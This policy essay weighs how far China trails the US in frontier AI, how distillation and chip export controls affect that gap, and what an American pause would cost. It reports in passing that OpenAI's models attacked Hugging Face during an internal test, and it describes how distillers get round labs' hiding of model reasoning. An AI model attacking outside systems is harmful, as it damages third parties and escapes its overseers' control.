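Even the raw US lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. It was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to short coding tasks and work by AI agents. The 90% confidence range for Kimi K3's preliminary Epoch score was about four points wide, equal to three to four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. More recently, Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to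 seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The follower can also nearly catch up in one skill while remaining behind on average. Zhipu said that GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified this claim when Noahpinion reported it in *America is still beating China in the AI race*. Still, a government worried about cyberattacks would care more about that test than about the average.

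Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the lead, which is a personal estimate. The wait was somewhat shorter in one known case, where Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026.

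### What compute and copying contribute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the lead from compute instead of test scores. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It then estimated that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months.

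Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Moonshot, one of the three companies, says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the gain from distillation depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much compute it has to train on them.

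IFP's figures equate a 16-fold compute advantage with a 13-month lead. That advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk, likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Those two doublings would cut the lead by 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. IFP had little data on how much distillation helps and relied on sources such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. If ChinaTalk is right to add two months to the measured lead, only about four months remain for all kinds of copying to explain. IFP's estimates have also changed. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) put the compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months,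 and said that countering distillation could add about seven more. The total would be about 15 months, but a tenfold advantage is worth only about 11 at 3.25 months per doubling. The seven-month estimate came from American industry, which has an interest in making distillation look important.

ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. A follower can draft without distillation. Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning, which sellers often offer far more cheaply months later. Ideas also spread through gossip, job changes and published hints. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

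Chinese companies have made important advances of their own, especially in efficiency. ChinaTalk doubts the view that these advances explain how the companies keep up with so few chips, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and American companies can adopt Chinese ideas too.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead

A follower that relies on drafting should slow down as it approaches a leader that has stopped. The economist Li Gan built a model of this. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month. Diffusion, Gan's term for knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

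T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the raw lead was the gap divided by the follower's speed:

raw lead = G₀ / (a + δG₀)

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the raw lead is six months and u, the ratio of the follower's gains from diffusion to those from its own research, is 3.9. Before the halt, the follower was gaining 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, so δ, the share of the gap it copies each month, is about 0.133. After the halt, it catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ = 1.59/0.133, or about 12 months. It closes 69 points in the first six months and the other 31 in the next six, because less remains to copy as the gap shrinks. A follower that gained the same 16.7 points a month entirely from its own research would not slow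 down and would catch up in six months.

### Where the 12 months come from

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had offered them as judgments in a worked example. He then calculated what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two figures to be consistent. The share is 80% in the simple version above and 81% in his full model, where growing compute and AI's help with research speed up both countries. Gan says that nobody has measured this share, and because he derived it from the 12-month figure, it cannot be evidence for that figure.

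The catch-up time is sensitive to how much followers copy rather than do their own research. Gan also ran the full model with followers that copy less and research more, keeping the six-month lag and the starting speed the same.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |

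IFP's figures provide a rough check independent of the AI Futures Project. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind, China could reach today's American frontier in at most about 13 months without further copying. It would need less time if it built on what it had already copied, and only six or seven months if it kept up its present speed. Gan's figure of 12 months is near the top of this range.

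In July, scaling01 projected that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu would each match Mythos Preview, an American model, in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after its launch. Extending the trend for the best Chinese models from any company gave 11 months. American companies kept releasing newer models after Mythos Preview launched in April, which gave their Chinese rivals more to copy. If the American companies had stopped, China might have taken longer to catch up. The projected date may already be too early for Zhipu, whose next flagship model, planned for November, is late. VOA reports that it may not appear until 2027.

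### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down keeps more of its advantage than one that halts. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. The gap never closes as long as v is at least as large as a, the speed of the follower's own research. In the example above, the leader could slow from 16.7 points a month to 3.4, about a fifth of its original speed, and stay in front.

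But the leader's safety margin would shrink. If it slowed to half speed, its lead would fall from 100 points towards 37. If it then had to halt after a serious accident, the follower would catch up in under seven months instead of 12. Slowing to a fifth of its former speed would eventually leave it almost no margin.

In Gan's full model, a leader that normally uses half its compute to make models more capable could cut that to 0.86% of its compute and keep its lead. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because, in Gan's calibration, the follower on its own produces only as much research as the leader would with 1.7% of its compute. IFP's estimate implies that China has about 6% as much compute as the United States. If China used that compute as productively as the leader does, the threshold would be about 3%.

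A leader that is overtaken could still win the race. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing. The follower passes it after about a year, then slows because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts with far more compute than it had before and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. But the follower would have had the better AI for about two years and could have used it in that time.

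### Safety rules that could raise the global risk

Gan finds that some safety rules could make the world less safe if they bind only the leader. He models an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists. In his model, the leader alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. That figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The global chance is 80% if the follower races too.

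One rule he tests is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep each month's danger below a limit. Another requires companies to do their AI research with an older model. If no other country were developing AI, the ceiling would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule would cut it to 68%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the global chance to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's rate, time to nearly catch up at a high level of capability.

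| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global chance if both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research with an older model | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute on capabilities, 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month halt at the start, with safety research | 29% | 94% |

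The finding that rules can backfire depends on the assumption, used in Gan's main results, that the first country to finish removes the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. If both countries run to the end instead, the ceiling leaves the risk about the same and the older-model rule slightly lowers it. Under either assumption, an early halt or a steady limit does better than a rule that takes effect mainly at the end. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

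### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis compares two policies the United States could adopt without an agreement with China. One limits what companies put into development, for instance by capping their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. The other lets them keep building but makes them hold each new model longer for safety testing before release.

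ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under input limits, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute. On IFP's figures, if American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. That lead would shrink to nearly five months if distillation still recovered half of it, or to little more than three if distillation still recovered 6.5 months.

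Delaying releases would do less damage to the lead. Suppose drafting is worth about six months to China and American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the best models on each side may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. American companies would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

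Delaying releases does not slow AI development, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. Nor would a delay stop spies from stealing a model or researchers from passing on ideas. Delays are more useful against misuse by outsiders. Fist and colleagues mention programmes that give defenders early access to new models, so they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same tools.

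A government that wanted to slow the most dangerous work would therefore need to limit inputs. It could also delay releases, as ChinaTalk suggests, to protect some of the lead it would otherwise lose through those limits.

### Making distillation harder

Measures against distillation could also give the United States more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months if the current crackdown on distillation holds Chinese companies back further.

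OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning from users and run software that flags attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says that testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

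Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where Chinese companies have copied most and come closest to the American frontier. It may also be the most dangerous skill to pass on, since a model that codes well can help build its successor or attack other people's systems.

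IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes that the US government consider putting offending companies on a trade blacklist and sanctioning those who help them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects the later stages of training and would slow interim releases first. Limits on rented compute would do more to hold back the large training runs behind flagship models.

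### Whether every month of lead counts

Many American officials and commentators think the United States has no months to spare. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said it was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The blog Noahpinion argues that a country with a large lead in AI hacking could wreck a rival's banks, and the rival would have no good way to retaliate. It also predicts that China will be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of models they distil, at a time when AI may be about to speed up AI research.

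Chinese AI leaders have been less confident about catching up. Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies a less than 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be widening. But they were talking about a race in which American companies kept going, so their doubts are a poor guide to what would happen if those companies stopped.

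The view that every month counts also doesn't specify how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied "the larger, the better". If no lead is ever enough, this view rules out a slowdown however dangerous AI becomes.

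Sacks and Amodei disagree about how L, the harm from the rival's move in the earlier test, grows during a slowdown. Amodei expects it to stay tolerable until the lead runs out. If every month counts, as Sacks holds, the harm starts at once, because the United States loses time it could have spent using a better model to prepare its defences. Sacks's view is more convincing for the end of a race than for the beginning. In Gan's model, half of the progress happens in the last three of the 18 months, so a three-month lead at the end is worth as much capability as the first 15 months produced. A country that plans to use part of its lead for safety would lose less by doing so early.

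## What a rival could build instead of frontier models

China could gain from an American pause without catching up at the frontier. It could make wider use of the models it already has, give away cheaper ones, or spend more on drones, hacking and nuclear weapons. None of these fully replaces a frontier lead, because a lead serves several purposes. Governments hope it will bring economic growth, influence over other countries' technology, better weapons and protection against coercion. A lead also helps a country build the next generation of models sooner, which none of the alternatives does, so a rival that wants to be first to automate AI research has to compete at the frontier.

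### Six beliefs about China's advantages

Qian examined six common reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning. Three concern what goes into AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three concern what happens to models after training: commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion through the economy. She argues that many of these have little bearing on progress at the frontier, and that people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

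Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. This is good evidence that established researchers are staying in the United States, although several well-known ones have left to lead AI work in China. Chinese companies pay about an eighth of American salaries, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to experiment. The retention figure is weaker evidence about young researchers who never leave China, and DeepSeek's success suggests that China can train its own. But training a new generation would take longer than any likely pause would last.

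China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China has less electricity per person and that its industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. The per-person figure matters little, because a data centre needs spare power nearby. Her better argument is that China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn more electricity into useful compute.

The belief that China has an advantage in data rests on its surveillance system and its privileged access to Chinese internet content. Raw text matters most in pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of general material. But Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another. Pre-training is also becoming less important. Qian cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined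 compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share used for later training on specialised tasks will have grown from about 5% to 55%. China's market for that kind of specialised data is still young.

The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, sees more promise in data from Chinese industry, which companies can use to improve their models (*Two Loops*, 2026). Such data could help China build better robots and factory software, but it would probably do much less for a general model that writes code. Qian is therefore persuasive in arguing that none of the three inputs would let China speed up much during a pause of a year or two.

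### Cheap open-weight models

A model's weights are the internal settings that training produces. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download, adapt and run the model. Leading Chinese companies often publish their weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret.

Chinese open models' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). By May 2026 customers there used the top Chinese companies' models about as much as the top American ones. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that American use grew by two-thirds in June while Chinese use tripled, which would put Chinese use about 80% higher. Low prices are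 a large part of the attraction. In one set of tests, the average task cost $2.75 with Anthropic's Fable, $0.95 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model.

OpenRouter is an imperfect guide to the whole market because its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese lead is narrower in Hugging Face downloads. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of them in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. But 63% of the new adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models.

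Some of these adapted models have government support. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten used public money to build its largest model on one of DeepSeek's, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation that will help spread Chinese AI abroad.

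This gives China influence over technical standards, but not much power to coerce. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, so Beijing can threaten only to withhold later versions. It may also withhold them for its own reasons. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's July speech called for both openness and control, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

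An American pause would make Chinese models more attractive. Customers pay more for American models because they get better results. If those models stopped improving, the quality gap would shrink while the price gap remained. Military strength would not prevent this. The United States could encourage more open models of its own, but those from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind the Chinese ones. It also can't easily block Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* notes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. The harm would be mostly commercial, though, and would grow slowly.

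### Wider use in industry, and the case against a frontier pause

Someone who accepts everything Qian says about inputs could still oppose a pause. Perhaps countries gain from AI mainly by using it widely, and the best model matters less than low prices, factories and state support. In that case, the United States would give up its main strength by pausing, while China would keep all of its strengths.

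*China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing is pursuing dominance through the adoption of cheap, open models that are easy to export. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this approach. An article from Harvard's Rajawali Institute for Asia adds that a lead in language models does not automatically bring a lead in robots and factories. To spread AI there, a country needs local governments that act on central plans, investors who will fund applications, manufacturers willing to use humanoid robots in their factories, and a large home market.

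If use matters more than having the best model, the United States loses less by pausing at the frontier, because it can still use the models it has. This weakens the objection to a pause, which holds only if Americans would make poor use of those models.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States would do well even with models no better than China's, because it has about nine times as much AI compute. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running models and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. The United States could therefore run many more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

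Parrack is convincing about work people do on computers but less so about factories, where compute is only one of the things a country needs and China may have more of the others. Seventeen times the compute would also bring much less than 17 times the benefit, since companies would use it on the most valuable tasks first. But China can fill its factories with robots whether or not the United States pauses, so most of the resulting harm does not count towards L in the earlier test.

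### Whether the obstacle is mostly psychological

Qian concludes that the China argument against regulation is "less of a capability problem than a psychological one". Statements by two American officials give this some support. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling China second in AI and "trailing substantially", and of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose". If the argument depended on measured capability, officials who thought the lead was large would be more willing to discuss giving up some of it.

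But a government can rationally want a larger lead. It doesn't know how much damage a Chinese lead would do, and when the worst outcome might be very bad, extra margin has some value however large the lead already is. Qian shows that several popular fears about China are exaggerated, but not that the United States would be safe if it fell behind. She also judges an advantage by whether it would change progress at the frontier during a pause, and a Chinese advantage in using current models could do harm without changing that progress.

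Whether the fear is justified may not matter much to a pause's survival, since a frightened government could abandon the pause as Anthropic abandoned its pledge. Better evidence about China would help only with officials who are open to persuasion, and some people probably use the argument because they already dislike regulation.

### Drones, missiles and hacking

Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances, the political scientist James Fearon writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. He expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers must cross ground where sensors and drones can find them. He adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is of little use without factories, trained troops and thousands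 of small decisions about how to use it. The United States could still work on all of these during a pause in frontier training.

Better missile targeting is a more serious danger. China could use it to disable American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks the United States can protect many of its missiles by putting them on submarines, bombers and trucks that are hard to find, but that would take time.

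Current models can hack, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and Zhipu claims to have caught up at finding software flaws. Such models would strengthen the cyberweapons that China already relies on in place of nuclear threats. Fearon suggests that mutual hacking might make war slightly less likely, because neither side could be sure that its own systems would work. But a country that could disable its enemy's communications and protect its own would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

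Parrack argues that with nine times China's compute, the United States could set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That would help it find security flaws first, but someone still has to install the fixes in every hospital and power station, and an attacker needs only one site where that hasn't happened.

### Nuclear and conventional forces as insurance

A country that has fallen behind in AI can still protect itself with nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because some of its weapons might survive an attack. He doubts that even superintelligent AI would change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at once, without being able to test the operation beforehand.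 Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs already smuggled into the attacker's cities.

Fearon says nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

Nuclear weapons are therefore a good replacement for a frontier lead if the purpose is to avoid coercion. China would have most reason to expand its arsenal if the United States raced ahead. Fearon accepts that smaller American improvements in finding and hitting missiles could provoke a costly and dangerous build-up, which fits the Chinese worries about AI described earlier. A pause might ease those worries. If China expanded its arsenal anyway, American nuclear forces could deter an attack much as they do now, and a better language model would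 add little to that deterrence.

More ships and conventional missiles would be more useful to China around Taiwan, where it wants to take territory as well as avoid coercion. But they take years to build, mostly in view of American satellites, and existing American forces could counter part of the increase.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

The United States also takes a risk if it keeps going, because a rival that expects a decisive American lead might attack before the lead arrives. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, lists possible targets, including data centres, chip plants, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, but also hacking, sabotage or assassination, which are harder to trace and so harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

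Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They might prefer to let the Americans do the hard work, learn from it through espionage, and count on using the results better. Attacking the United States would then cut off a source of their own progress. Other analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, China has less reason to risk one. But Mueller stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe, and frightened leaders may not share Fearon's confidence.

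Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a weaker state that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its partly automated "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and want the United States to avoid provoking such a race.

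If a pause made an attack less likely, it would increase B, the benefit of abstaining, even if China kept developing its own models. The size of the increase would depend on how soon China expected the Americans to start again.

### Making a promise not to exploit a lead believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for a way to reduce the danger of preventive war without stopping AI development. The United States would promise never to "trample" another country, meaning to use powerful AI to threaten its survival. They call this promise restraint, and leave aside proposals to stop building such systems.

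The promise is hard to make believable because an aggressive government would make it too. In Kydd's model, a benign government can distinguish itself from a hostile one by making a gesture that requires sacrifice. Patell and Guest find that this doesn't work here, because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. It expects to dominate everyone later, so it will make any sacrifice that a peaceful government would make.

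Suppose an aggressive government with a decisive lead would get 100 from trampling its rivals and 10 from leaving them alone. If it has already spent 30 on a gesture of goodwill, both payoffs fall by 30, to 70 and −20, so it still tramples them. A deposit that it forfeits only by breaking a promise to leave them alone would work better, but the deposit would have to be worth more than 90. AI might also make the country so rich that a deposit that once looked enormous no longer mattered. And a later president may want different things from the one who made the promise.

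A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to China, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. A surer method would be to build AI systems that could not or would not help with trampling, but developers don't yet know how to make models refuse reliably. They would also have to ensure that each model passed the limit on to its successors, and convince China that there was no secret model without it.

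For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures. Officials would hold regular talks with rivals, and companies would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The government would adopt internal rules on who may use powerful AI and how. Hardware that prevents certain uses could follow, but it may take several years to develop.

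They are more hopeful because rivals are probably uncertain. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. It may also expect to catch up later. Each of these views reduces the reassurance Washington has to provide. This is reasonable, but it means the promise works least well when China is most afraid and an attack is most likely. A pause would help in that case because it would delay the decisive lead itself.

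### Which substitutes would put most pressure on a pause

| What China could build | What the United States could offset it with during a pause | Whether resuming frontier training would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap open-weight models | Lower prices and open models of its own; armed forces are irrelevant | Somewhat, by restoring the difference in quality |
| Wider use in industry, including robots | More compute for running models, though this helps less in factories | Little |
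| Drones | Existing forces and drones of its own | Little |
| Better targeting for conventional missiles | Submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, if it has time to adapt | Somewhat |
| Cyber operations with current models | Many AI defenders, but slow repairs | Yes, by finding flaws earlier |
| More nuclear weapons | Existing nuclear forces | Very little |

China could build drones and nuclear weapons with or without a pause, so a pause would add little to the harm from them. Open-weight models would cost American companies money, and those companies would lobby against the pause, but Washington would have time to respond.

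Cyber operations would put the most pressure on a pause. China needs no new factories for them, and American armed forces can threaten retaliation but cannot repair a vulnerable network. In most of the historical cases where restraint ended, the abandoned capability would have countered the threat, and a better American model might well counter cyberattacks. A serious attack that officials blamed on a Chinese model could end a pause within days, even if the attackers used nothing more advanced than American companies already had.

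Missile targeting comes second, because it bears directly on a war over Taiwan and a delay of a few months could matter. A government could relieve some of the pressure by letting companies keep training models for cyber defence, but attackers can also use a model that finds flaws for defenders.

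## How the concentrated supply of AI chips affects a pause

China can make its own drones and nuclear weapons, but to catch up in frontier AI it would need large numbers of advanced chips, many of which still come from American designs and foreign factories. In none of the nine historical cases could the restrained side cut off its rival's supply of the weapon. The United States can partly cut off China's supply of AI chips, which would slow China's efforts to catch up in AI during an American pause. Because so few companies can make the chips, two governments that both wanted to stop could also count the chips. But both advantages would shrink if export controls pushed China to build its own chip industry.

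### From ASML's machines to Nvidia's chips

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article also published in English by Mint, that one of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Smuggling one is therefore unlikely. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the machines to China since 2019.

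TSMC in Taiwan uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it faster.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Nearest Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (the only one) | Older types of machine, with some foreign parts |
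| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (the only one) | None of comparable quality |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | CXMT |
| Processor design | Nvidia | Huawei |

Most of these suppliers are outside the United States. Washington influences them through diplomacy and through a rule that extends its export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. A pause that relied on the supply chain would therefore need several allies to cooperate. China also has some leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need.

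### Buying, smuggling and renting

Chinese companies get much of their compute by working around the export controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, Hindustan Times reported in early December 2026. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to account for about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

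With remote access, a company rents time on chips in someone else's data centre. Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

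Smugglers in one case replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. That network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. But smuggling on the scale the Institute for Progress estimates must involve many such networks.

Enforcement can work when governments put effort into it. After the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes. This year, Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type that is meant for gaming and design and falls just under the American limits.

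### The American controls of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued an interim rule on remote access. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

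According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a group of chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

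By comparison, training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit at each site would need between 130 and 300 sites to match that. The rule also counts data centres together if they share work.

The rule also covers some obvious workarounds. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a licence if a customer would use the compute to train models for Chinese companies, so a foreign firm cannot simply train a model and hand it over. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already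 serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies. Factories also need a licence before they deliver advanced chips to a designer that the US government has not approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That requirement makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its designs made abroad through a front company.

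The rule has some weak points. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, and a company could try to switch the chips running them to training. It also relies on data centres to find out who really owns their customers. Nvidia had already told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, but its recent B300 chips still turned up in a data centre that China Telecom was using.

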